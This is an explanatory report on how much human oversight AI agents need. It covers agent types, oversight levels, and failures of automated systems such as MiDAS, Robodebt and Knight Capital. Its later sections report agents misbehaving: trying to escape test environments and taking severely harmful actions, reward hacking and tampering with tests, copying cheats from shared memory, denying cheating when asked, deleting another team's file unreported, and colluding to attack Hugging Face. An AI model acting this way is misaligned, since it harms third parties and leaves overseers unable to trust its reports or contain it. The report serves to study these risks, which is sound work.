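# When AI agents can run without human oversight: agent type, stakes and organisational readiness

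## What an agent is, and what human oversight of one can mean

An AI agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. Organisations use agents to issue refunds, file expenses, change software and shut down overheating machines. Human oversight means people checking, stopping or correcting those actions. It ranges from approving each one in advance to reading a sample of the records a month later. How much oversight an agent needs depends partly on its type.

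The usual definition of an agent comes from the chapter *Intelligent Agents* in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence. An agent is anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. Software, for example, receives keystrokes, file contents and network packets, and acts by displaying text, writing files and sending packets. The definition even covers a pocket calculator, as Russell and Norvig admit. They offer it as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents.

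Companies that sell language models often use "agent" in a narrower sense. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines an agent as a model that directs its own steps and tool use instead of following a fixed script. A script that pays refunds by formula would not qualify. The wider sense is more useful for decisions about oversight, because a script with access to the company's bank account can lose money even though it follows fixed steps.

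### Types of agent

Russell and Norvig sort agents by how they choose an action. A simple reflex agent responds only to its present input, using condition-action rules ("if this, then do that"), so the same input always produces the same output. A thermostat, for example, turns the heating on when the room falls below the set temperature.

A model-based reflex agent also follows rules, but it stores information about things it cannot currently sense. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner may store where the chair legs were. Russell and Norvig give the example of an automated taxi behind an older car. A single video frame may not show whether the car's red lights are brake lights, so the taxi has to keep the previous frame and check whether a pair of lights has just come on.

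Rules of this kind are little help at a road junction, where the correct turn depends on the destination. A goal-based agent has a description of the result it should reach and works out which actions lead there, as a satellite navigation system does. If the destination changes, its behaviour changes too, whereas a reflex agent would need new rules. A utility-based agent also scores possible outcomes, weighting each by its likelihood. This lets it choose between several ways of reaching a goal, as a route planner does when it weighs journey time against tolls and fuel.

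A learning agent changes how it acts in response to feedback, as a spam filter does when people mark messages as junk. Russell and Norvig split a learning agent into four parts. One part chooses actions, and another, the critic, compares the results with a fixed standard. The learning element uses that feedback to change how the agent chooses, and a problem generator proposes experiments the agent might learn from. If the taxi cuts left across three lanes and other drivers swear at it, the critic passes this on and the learning element adds a rule against the manoeuvre.

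That new rule is a condition-action rule like the thermostat's, except that the agent learned it from experience. IBM's *Types of AI agents*, a vendor's introduction to the subject, lists learning agents as a fifth type, and many summaries do the same. Russell and Norvig's arrangement is better. They have four basic types and treat learning separately, as one way an agent's program can come into being, so an agent of any type can be learned. For example, a shop's fraud check might read "decline if the order exceeds $300 and the account is under nine days old". That looks like a rule a manager wrote, but a statistical procedure may have picked both numbers from past orders.

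For oversight, the relevant difference between agents is where their behaviour comes from. Here, a *reflex agent* follows fixed condition-action rules that people wrote, whether or not it stores a picture of its surroundings. A *learning agent* gets its behaviour from training or experience, whether or not it keeps changing in use.

Today's language-model agents are learning agents in this sense. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe them as built on models that acquire their abilities from large amounts of data and generic learning algorithms, without pre-programmed rules. In most products, the model's weights (the numbers set during training) stay fixed while the agent works. The instructions, files and results of earlier steps given to the model vary from one run to the next. In operation, these agents are goal-based. People mostly set the goal, as Chai and Railton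 note, and the agent forms the sub-goals and plans.

An agent usually has reflex rules around its model as well. Anthropic breaks an agent down into the model, the tools it can use, the environment it runs in, and a "harness" of instructions and guardrails. In its example, an employee asks the agent to submit receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, finds the amount and vendor, categorises the expense and files it, adjusting its plan if the company's system rejects a hotel bill. The harness might include a rule to flag anything above $100, or never to submit without the employee's confirmation. Such a rule can be an instruction the model must interpret or a check in ordinary code that runs regardless of what the model produces, and only the code is strictly a reflex rule. A single product can therefore combine a learned planner with hand-written rules, which makes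 it hard to give one verdict on the whole product.

### Four forms of oversight

Suppose an online shop runs an agent that reads complaints, looks up the order and refunds the customer. Someone writes in about a broken $40 kettle. The shop could oversee the refund in any of four ways.

- **Approval.** The agent prepares the refund, and an employee must say yes before the money moves. People often call this having a human in the loop.
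- **Supervision.** The agent pays at once, while an employee watches refunds going through on a screen and can stop it. The common name is human on the loop.
- **Audit.** The agent pays, and an employee later checks all of the day's refunds, or perhaps one in twenty.
- **Unattended operation.** No person approves or watches refunds as they happen. Managers have still set the limits, say $50 a refund and $2,000 a day, and a named manager answers for the result.

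The forms of oversight differ in when a person can act. An employee who spots a mistaken refund at the approval stage prevents it. A supervisor has to notice before the payment clears, and an auditor can only try to recover the money and fix the cause. The same shop might combine these forms by requiring approval for refunds above $200, letting smaller ones run unattended, and auditing a sample of those every Monday.

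A person can approve each action, a batch of actions, or a whole plan. Anthropic added a plan mode to its coding agent, Claude Code, because people tended to tune out repeated requests for permission. In this mode, the user reviews and edits the intended steps once, at the start, and can still intervene later. The user approves the strategy, then does something closer to supervising the steps that follow.

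Long tasks push organisations in this direction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats approving every action as impossible once agents carry out long chains of actions, and recommends combining approval checkpoints, live monitoring, batch review and oversight assisted by other AI systems. "Impossible" may be too strong, but Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) did find less human involvement in more complex tasks. Across nearly a million tool calls, meaning single uses of a tool by an agent, it found some human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. One explanation it gives is that step-by-step approval becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Another is that complex tasks come disproportionately from experienced users, who grant agents more independence anyway.

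### Five roles for the user

Researchers have graded the independence of machines for decades, beginning with Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea vehicles. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) set out a widely used scale for AI agents in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and they name each level after the user's role. To show that the level is a design choice, they vary only the level while giving the same model, with the same tools on the same computer, the same request five times. The request is to help the user understand generative AI's economic impact in the United States since 2022.

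| Level and user's role | What the agent does | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| L1, operator | Suggests search queries, summarises pages and completes code on demand | Plans and drives the work |
| L2, collaborator | Drafts a plan and carries out its share of the tasks | Edits the plan, does other tasks, can take over at any time |
| L3, consultant | Leads the planning and the work, and asks for preferences and advice | Comments, requests changes, can pause the agent but not take over directly |
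| L4, approver | Works alone until it meets a login screen, a failure it cannot resolve or an action that needs sign-off | Removes the obstacle, says yes or no |
| L5, observer | Produces the finished report, working around obstacles by itself | Reads the activity logs, can press an emergency off-switch |

These roles don't map neatly onto the four forms of oversight. An L4 "approver" hears from the agent only about obstacles and consequential actions, so an L4 refund agent could pay most customers without asking anyone. At L5, a person who watches the log and is ready to switch the agent off is supervising it, though crudely, but if nobody reads the log until days later, the arrangement is an audit. Feng and colleagues also allow the "user" to be another AI agent, so a system can sit at L2, with constant consultation, and involve no person.

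The labels can mislead, because two companies could each report a "consultant-level" agent and mean nearly opposite things. On an older scale by Morris and colleagues, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces, "consultant" describes the AI, which contributes only when a person invokes it. For Feng and colleagues, the consultant is the human, and the agent leads.

Most products occupy a range of levels. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) applied the scale to 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025, using public documents without testing the products. Chat assistants mostly ran at L1 to L3 and browser agents at L4 to L5. On business platforms, people had close control while designing an agent (L1 to L2), but the deployed agent often ran at L3 to L5, triggered by events such as an incoming email or a changed database record. Four of the 30 agents executed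 tasks autonomously but had no documented way to stop them, which is less documented control than L5 provides.

### Autonomy and reach

Autonomy is about who decides. An agent's *reach* is what it can do once the decision is made, which depends on its tools, its permissions and the data it can see. Feng and colleagues call this agency. In their example, an agent that runs unsupervised in the background all day but can use only a calculator has a great deal of autonomy and almost no reach.

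*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) also grades reach in five steps. At the first, the agent works only on text that someone gives it. At the second, it has local tools but no outside access, and at the third, it can read outside sources but not change them. At the fourth, it can make changes that are easy to undo, such as creating a draft record. At the fifth, it can make changes that are hard to undo, such as payments and final submissions. One of the paper's examples is an agent that scans new legislation around the clock and posts briefings to an internal dashboard. It can run almost unsupervised because it cannot alter any official record. The opposite case is an agent that can update databases and send formal notices, but takes each step only when an official triggers it.

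Safin and Balta also point out that whether an action can be reversed doesn't depend on who authorised it. A manager's signature does not make a bank transfer easier to recall. They argue that agents with more autonomy should have less reach, since people have fewer chances to correct their errors. This position rests on reasoning, and they present the curves they draw for it as a sketch not based on measurements.

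An agent's capability is separate from its permission to act. In *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), Zheng, Dong and colleagues at the oil company ExxonMobil compare the agent with an employee who is able to do a task but still needs a signature first. They argue that capability limits how much freedom an organisation could sensibly grant, but the organisation may choose to grant much less. It can also give a weaker system more freedom within a narrow task.

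Russell and Norvig use "autonomy" in an older sense, to mean the degree to which an agent relies on its own experience instead of its designer's prior knowledge. By that standard, an agent that has learned a great deal is highly autonomous even if it waits for permission before every step.

### What "without oversight" means

People regularly confuse two meanings of "without human oversight". One is that no person approves individual actions. The other is that no one has set the agent's limits, can stop it or answers for what it does. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on AI in software security, Ghanem (2026) traces most disputes about human oversight to a related confusion between approving each action and supervising an agent within limits set beforehand.

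Ghanem separates three human roles. An operator performs or approves individual actions. A supervisor adjusts the agent's limits, watches it and can halt it. An accountable owner decides what the system is for, accepts the remaining risk and answers for outcomes. At Ghanem's highest level of autonomy, only the owner remains. People always keep authority over what the system ought to do, accountability, and the power to stop it as a last resort, none of which requires them to approve individual actions such as refunds.

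At the top of Zheng and colleagues' scale, agents act without step-by-step supervision, but the organisation that delegated the authority is still accountable. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026), a paper on critical infrastructure, even the "human-out-of-the-loop" mode has preset safety constraints and fallbacks.

The confusion also affects how people read evidence. In Anthropic's data, newer users of Claude Code let it run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. The rate at which users interrupted the agent mid-task also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to around 9%. At least some of them had moved from approval to supervision, though the approval figures alone could be read as people giving up oversight. The figures don't measure how many mistakes the interruptions caught. The same study reports that 73%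 of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop "in some way", which could cover several quite different arrangements.

The question, then, is which actions an agent can take without anyone approving or watching at the time, given that a named person has set its limits and will answer for the result. Whether anyone should build fully autonomous agents is a separate question.

An organisation deciding whether an agent can run without human oversight should start with the type of agent, because this affects how well past tests can predict its future behaviour. It should then consider the harm a wrong action could do and what the law requires, either of which may settle the question early. Next, it should ask whether a human reviewer would actually catch the agent's mistakes, and which technical limits could prevent them instead. It needs these answers before it can sensibly choose a form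 of oversight for each action, check that it has the people and records to sustain that choice, and plan how to remove approval in stages and how to restore it.

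## Agents that follow fixed rules: when they can be left alone

Reflex agents are the strongest candidates for running unattended, because people can work out in advance what they will do. The same input, with the same stored information, always leads to the same action, so a test result stays valid until someone changes the rules or the software that runs them.

People can also read the rules. Suppose the online shop's refund agent gives a refund if the order is under 30 days old, costs less than $50 and is the customer's first refund this year. Three yes-or-no conditions have only eight combinations, so an employee can test them all. Thirty conditions would have more than a billion, but a programmer can sometimes prove that the agent will never do a particular thing without testing every case. If every path to a payment passes through a check that the amount is below $50, no order can produce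 a $60 refund.

The other reason to let these agents run without oversight is speed. A cut-off switch can stop an overheating motor in a fraction of a second, and the motor could burn out while an employee read a request for approval.

All of this shows that the agent will follow its rules, but following them may still be wrong. The rule could be mistaken, for instance if the law lets customers return faulty goods for longer than 30 days. The inputs could be false, as when a courier's system marks every parcel as lost. Or the rule's assumptions could stop being true, for instance because a fraudster has learned to open a new account for each $49 order. The refund agent would pass all eight tests in each of these situations.

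### Collision avoidance and the Überlingen accident

The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) on airliners is a reflex agent that can reasonably be left alone. It exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft, tracks their distance and height, and estimates how soon they will meet. If two aircraft get too close, each unit issues an instruction, called a resolution advisory. The units coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". Nobody approves the advisory, but the pilots still have to carry it out.

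On 1 July 2002 a Boeing 757 freighter and a Tupolev Tu-154 passenger jet were converging at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. A Swiss air traffic controller told the Tupolev crew to descend. The aviation journalist David Learmount, drawing on the flight recorders and control tapes, reported that they had already started down when TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, instructed them to climb. They kept descending, and seven seconds later the controller repeated his instruction. One person in the cockpit pointed out that the device said "climb", and another answered that the controller was guiding them down. The 757 crew had immediately obeyed their own TCAS instruction to descend. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board, according to the official German inquiry, the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

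The two TCAS units had issued compatible instructions, and the aircraft would probably have missed each other if both crews had followed them. They would probably also have missed if TCAS had issued no instructions, with the Tupolev descending and the 757 staying level. The danger came from having two uncoordinated sources of instructions and no clear rule about which took precedence. FlightGlobal reported in *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* that the investigators criticised the Swiss air traffic service and found that the international rules on responding to advisories were ambiguous. The rules now require pilots to follow the advisory when it conflicts with a controller's instruction.

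At the time, Learmount described the accident as Europe's first mid-air collision since 1976 and the world's first that such devices should have prevented. That record is only modest evidence that the rules work, since controllers and separation standards also keep aircraft apart. But the accident shows that adding a person to a working automatic system can make it less safe if nobody has settled whose instruction takes priority.

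### MiDAS: fraud findings by fixed rule

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency gave a reflex agent a much harder job in October 2013, when it replaced a 30-year-old mainframe with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which cost about $44 million. In *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, the risk analyst Robert Charette (2018) writes that the agency wanted to pay only people entitled to benefits, respond faster, and save money by cutting more than 400 jobs, about a third of its staff. Soon after the launch, the number of people suspected of fraud was five times the old average, and the agency at first called the system a great success.

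In *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described MiDAS as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". Laws written for AI may not apply to a system this simple. MiDAS used "logic trees", branching sets of if-then rules that the agency had drawn up. When an employer's wage records disagreed with a person's claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. The claimant had ten days to reply online or fourteen by post.

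If the claimant did not reply, the rules called for a finding of intentional fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if the claimant also said that any false information was unintentional. One such answer was "I needed the money", according to *Michigan unemployment system designed to slow payments working all too well* by the Sugar Law Center, whose lawyers sued the state over the system. Fraud requires an intention to deceive, but the court found that MiDAS was not programmed to determine whether a claimant had one.

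Under another rule, the agency spread quarterly wages evenly across the weeks, because employers often reported pay by the quarter while benefits depended on weekly earnings. If someone earned $6,000 in the first six weeks of a quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the remaining seven, the rule would assign them about $460 for each of the thirteen weeks. They would appear to have worked throughout and hidden it. In one file before the court, the agency had found that a woman earned exactly $733.45 in each of thirteen consecutive weeks. She later admitted fraud in a bankruptcy settlement, so her file illustrates the method but does not prove a false accusation.

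Much of the data was also bad. The Detroit Free Press obtained agency records, and Government Technology carried its account in *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. Some records from the old mainframe had not transferred properly, and others were corrupted or permanently lost. MiDAS could not read faxes and letters that staff had scanned into a separate filing system, so it accused people of withholding information they had already sent in. It found one landscaping worker guilty of fraud even though he had accurately reported quitting a job and the agency had denied him benefits for that reason. A judge threw out the finding in April 2014 and blamed a "glitch" in the new system. The agency did not stop the automatic findings until more than a year later, and it would neither confirm nor deny that it had a data problem.

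### Penalties and missed notices

After a fraud finding, MiDAS billed the claimant for the benefits, plus interest and a penalty of two to four times the overpayment. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, it began collection, which could mean seizing tax refunds and then wages. In *Automated Stategraft*, the lawyer Rachael Kohl describes a client, a disabled veteran, who had received $8,946 in benefits and got a bill for more than $50,000. Michigan later cut its maximum penalty from 400% to 100%.

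Many people learned of the accusation only when their money was taken. MiDAS reviewed claims going back six years, so it often contacted people who had long since stopped receiving benefits. According to an earlier District Court opinion, some questionnaires were never sent and others went to online accounts that their owners no longer used. Letters went to old addresses. The notices gave the 30-day limit for appeals but didn't mention that a claimant with good cause could appeal late.

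Courts disagreed about how unfair this was. In 2023 a federal appeals court considered the claims of the four people still pursuing one of the lawsuits, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*. The agency had sent each of them a questionnaire and notices, and state law gave them several levels of appeal before the agency took any money. The court granted two supervisors immunity without deciding whether the notices met constitutional standards.

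### How often MiDAS was wrong, and what staff added

A state review made public in December 2016 had checked 22,427 of MiDAS's 53,633 fraud determinations. Bridge Michigan reported that the review confirmed only 1,462 as fraud, so about 93% of those checked were wrong. That percentage covers only the cases reviewed by then, though Kohl and others apply it to every finding MiDAS made. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gave a fuller count the following August and separated the cases the computer had decided alone from those it had passed to an investigator.

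| Review | Cases checked | Fraud findings overturned |
|---|---|---|
| First review, computer alone | 22,427 | 93% |
| Final review, computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Final review, computer then investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

These figures count wrong findings of *fraud*. According to the agency, most people whose cases were reversed had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to deceive anyone. The final review also left out 4,955 cases already settled through appeals.

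The error rate was about half as high when an investigator took part, but at 44% it was still far too high for accusations of fraud. The investigators may not account for the whole difference, because the cases that reached them may have been different to begin with.

Staff did not do better partly because they used the same logic trees as the computer, so they could work carefully and still reach the wrong answer. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), published partway through the review, reports that the agency had reversed 6,872 of the 14,454 staff-involved cases it had checked. In 72% of those reversals, the original finding rested on averaging wages over a quarter, a practice that the US Department of Labor later disallowed.

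Other reversals suggest that a person can add evidence the computer lacks. In 15% of them, the agency reached the claimant and obtained new information. In another 7.5%, the information had arrived after the original decision and was sitting in the file. A reviewer needs to be able to phone the claimant or find the missing fax, because rerunning the rule on the same data gives no basis for correcting the decision.

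A consultancy advising the agency had proposed a compromise in which MiDAS would recommend a decision and an examiner would review it. Examiners would have needed a manager's approval to disagree, which would have made agreeing easier. The consultants also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination", though some of that reluctance may have been good judgement.

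Warnings also came from inside the agency. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the policy unit, testified that he had advised against the fraud logic trees and that nobody acted on his advice, as the District Court recorded in 2021. Geskey had not reviewed whether averaging was legal. In August 2015, after staff reported that MiDAS was finding fraud too often, the agency's director had the automatic findings switched off. Three months later, the Department of Labor formally concluded that those findings had broken federal rules.

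From then on, trained staff investigated and decided every fraud case, contacting the claimant or employer if they needed more information, as the agency explained in *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017). Michigan also passed a law against basing fraud findings solely on discrepancies identified by a computer. MiDAS stayed in use, but a person had to verify any fraud it flagged.

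Correcting the errors took much longer. The agency said in 2017 that it was refunding more than $20.8 million. In January 2024 a state court approved a further $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. By then some claimants had lost their homes or gone bankrupt.

### Robodebt: accurate data and an unlawful rule

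Australia's benefits agency, Centrelink, made the averaging mistake on a national scale in a debt-recovery scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019 and became known as Robodebt. The system took a person's annual income from tax records and divided it evenly across 26 fortnights. If the result was higher than the income the person had reported while on benefits, the agency asked for an explanation and could raise a debt if the person didn't explain the difference satisfactorily.

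Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and then lost their job would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including while out of work. The debt would be false even if the tax figure and the division were correct.

The rule was unlawful because Australian law based these benefits on what people earned each fortnight, and an annual average is not evidence of that. The agency also could not make up for the missing evidence by requiring people to disprove the debt, often years later. In 2018 Charette reported that more than 20% of notices were wrong or greatly overstated the debt. The government insisted that the system was working as intended, which was true in the narrow sense that it applied its rule as designed. In November 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was invalid, and it later refunded more than A$700 million.

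### Knight Capital: 45 minutes without a stop

On 1 August 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of an error that lasted about 45 minutes. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), published by the US markets regulator, the SEC, sets out the causes. Knight had updated the program that sent its customers' orders to stock exchanges, but a technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers. The update reused a setting that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg, and the setting still switched on Power Peg on the server without the new code.

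Power Peg was supposed to stop buying or selling once it had filled a customer's order. Years earlier, Knight had moved the counter that triggered this stop and had never retested the function. The server therefore kept trading and produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders.

Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the program with those coming in, and no procedure for halting the program when it malfunctioned. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but reaching the limit did not stop trading. One of Knight's trading groups had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies, but the faulty program had none.

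Senior staff at Knight saw the positions growing when the market opened, but their monitoring screen did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. An internal system had also sent 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but they were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. When engineers tried to fix the fault, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which spread the problem to those servers. According to the SEC, Knight paid a $12 million penalty, and a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the event.

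### When a reflex agent can run unattended

The domain needs to be narrow, meaning that the agent's inputs contain what the decision depends on. Distance, height and closing speed are most of what TCAS needs. MiDAS had wage records and questionnaire answers, which could reveal a discrepancy but seldom whether it was intentional. It could reasonably have flagged discrepancies without oversight, as long as a person investigated them before anyone called them fraud. An organisation can often divide a task this way and leave the agent alone with the part for which its data is sufficient.

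Someone also has to check the rule against its purpose. Programmers can confirm that the software averages wages correctly, but it takes someone who knows benefits law to see that averaging is the wrong calculation. The best test is to run the rule on real cases whose correct answers people have worked out independently. Someone should then check the version running on every machine, which Knight failed to do.

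Inputs need their own checks. An agent should be able to distinguish a claimant who sent nothing from one whose fax is in a system the agent cannot read. Where it can't, it should not act on the missing information, so it needs a safe state to fall back on. For a benefits agency, a sensible safe state is to keep the case open without penalty until a person has made contact with the claimant. MiDAS did the reverse and imposed the most serious outcome available when claimants did not respond. Knight's obvious safe state was to disconnect from the market, but nothing triggered it and the staff had no guidance on when to disconnect themselves.

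Errors should also be quickly visible to a person or system that can stop the agent. Evidence of MiDAS's errors built up in appeal judges' decisions for more than a year while the agency kept issuing findings. Knight's errors were visible within minutes, but its system acted so fast that only an automatic limit would have stopped it in time.

An agent that makes decisions about people needs a working appeals process, which a thermostat does not. People need to receive a notice that states the accusation and gives them time to answer before they lose money. Michigan had several levels of appeal, but they were little use to someone who first heard of the case when a tax refund was taken.

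These conditions come from a few well-documented cases, mostly disasters, and nobody has tested whether they predict which systems will fail. I would still treat a missing condition as a reason not to leave a reflex agent alone with consequential decisions. Fixing the rule, the data or the stopping mechanism is often better than having a person review each action, because the reviewer may apply the same bad rule, as Michigan's investigators did.

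A reflex agent can be predictable and still be wrong, because it repeats a bad rule's mistake in every case the rule covers. This regularity also makes the mistake easy to find. If 85% of the computer's fraud findings were wrong, an examiner who properly investigated twenty random findings in the first month could have expected to find about seventeen errors.

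## Agents that learn: why good test results can stop holding

A learning agent's mistakes are less consistent than those MiDAS made. It may deal correctly with 200 complaints about broken kettles and mishandle the next one, and nobody can read its weights as a lawyer could have read Michigan's logic trees. Organisations instead test the agent on many cases and count the failures. How well those results hold a month later depends on what has changed since the tests.

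### What can change after testing

Most language-model agents keep the same weights between updates, so the agent itself may not have changed since the test. Test results are most reliable then, but they are still statistical. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same complaint can lead to a refund on one run and a refusal on the next. If the shop tries 300 typical complaints and sees no mistakes, it can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. At 1,000 refunds a day, that could still mean up to ten wrong ones daily. With the fixed-rule refund agent, one test of a given order shows how the agent will handle that order until someone edits the rules.

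Even this limited assurance lasts only while real complaints resemble the test ones. If the shop starts selling furniture, or a fraud ring discovers which stories get money, the error rate can rise even though the agent itself has not changed.

When a supplier updates its model, the organisation is no longer running the model it tested. In September 2026 Anthropic published results for eight of its models in the same simulated situations. In one, the agent faced a security exercise whose only solution lay outside the systems it was permitted to use. In another, it could not finish a technical task without probing or breaking out of its test environment. The table shows the share of runs in which each of six of these models misbehaved.

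| Claude model | Took a severely harmful action | Tried to leave the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

A company that moved from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have had an agent that tried to break out less often but took severely harmful actions nearly twice as often. Because an update can improve one behaviour and worsen another, the company has to test the new model rather than rely on results from the old one. The absolute rates are a poor guide to ordinary use because an automated tester was trying to provoke misconduct. Anthropic also has reservations about how precisely the results rank its models.

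Stored memory can change how an agent behaves even when nobody updates the agent and its underlying model stays the same. Many agents save notes on past tasks, customers' preferences and procedures that worked, and read them later. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which traces of each task become memory, which then affects how the agent handles later tasks.

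Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested what happens when the stored material includes bad examples. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work and could cheat by passing an automated check without properly doing the task. When the record was empty and the instructions said that passing the visible tests was enough, 33% cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% did. Most agents copied a cheat even when the record labelled it as rejected. The effect carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

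Vaid kept the agents' training the same and varied what they had seen. A company that tests its agent with an empty memory has therefore tested it only as it will be on its first day. Vaid's tasks made cheating easy, so the percentages don't apply to refunds, but a refund agent could change in a similar way. If its notes record that a customer was happy after an unjustified refund, it may handle the next complaint the same way. Researchers have begun to test for such changes, which they call "mis-evolution". *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) examines them in agents that add to their own memory and tools.

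Training an agent while it is in use changes its weights. Each round produces an agent that nobody has tested, and the feedback it learns from may be poor. Suppose the shop's fraud check retrains every night on the day's orders. It gets data on an order's outcome only if it accepted the order. If it starts wrongly declining everyone from one postcode, it will never get the data that would correct the mistake.

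Bad feedback in training can affect an agent's behaviour beyond the tasks it was trained on. Anthropic trained a version of Opus 4.8 in environments that encouraged cheating, then placed it in a simplified simulation of a real cyberattack. That version attacked an outside company in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models did. Training can also improve an agent. During Opus 5's training, its average score for biased reasoning fell from about 4.4 to 1.7 on a ten-point scale where lower is better. In both cases, tests done before the extra training would have been a bad guide to the resulting agent.

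### Unfamiliar cases

Training adjusts a model until it does well on its examples. It usually does well on similar cases too, but its behaviour becomes harder to predict the more a case differs from those examples. Suppose the shop has tested its refund agent on broken and missing goods, and a customer writes that their kettle works but the manufacturer has recalled it as a fire risk. A programmer could make a fixed-rule agent stop when a case like this matches none of its conditions. A learning agent will usually produce an answer anyway. It might decline the refund because the kettle isn't broken, and word the refusal as confidently as its correct replies, so an employee skimming them would have no reason to check this one.

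Testers, like agents, can miss unfamiliar cases because nobody thought of them. Before the 2026 incidents described below, Anthropic had never tested its models on a security exercise that mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real and that could not be solved within its limits. Its pre-release checks gave no warning of misconduct as serious as in those incidents.

### Pursuing the score instead of the goal

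Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which software scores the agent's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is a proxy for what the developer wants. For example, a programming task might count as finished when all its tests pass, and an agent can achieve that by writing correct code or by altering the tests, which researchers call reward hacking. If altering the tests earns the score often enough, training makes the agent more likely to do it, and the agent may continue in work that nobody is scoring.

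Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It measures, among other things, how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test of 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. One agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

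Of the 20 models tested on Gray Swan's scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6% and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. These rates differ by a factor of nearly eighty, and widely even among Google's models, so neither a general verdict on learning agents nor the developer's name is much of a guide to how often a given model cheats. The rates also don't predict how a model will behave in a particular job. For example, an agent that cheated in 0.8% of test runs won't necessarily mishandle 0.8% of a shop's refunds.

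Cheating also inflates the test scores that organisations use to choose an agent. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited every attempt. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the time, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating. Some searched the internet for published solutions and others read the answers from the test's own files, so their scores were misleading from the start.

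When the models were explicitly told not to cheat and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still obtained passes by cheating, and four cheated more after an anti-cheating instruction. Asking an agent whether it cheated isn't a dependable check either. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

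### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The most detailed independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which covers about a week of activity. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 joined the attack, even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks.

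Some of the test's tasks were impossible because its creators had unintentionally included software flaws that could not be exploited in the required way. Many of the agents given those tasks started looking for a way to cheat. They soon worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they also concluded that the scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify any answer they had not obtained by the intended method. METR found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, and secondarily to steal the answers.

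As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built the check that the agents were trying to defeat. The agents could have submitted their answers and received the marks. Instead, they acted on a guess about how the scorer worked, so an organisation can't predict such behaviour just by knowing what it measures.

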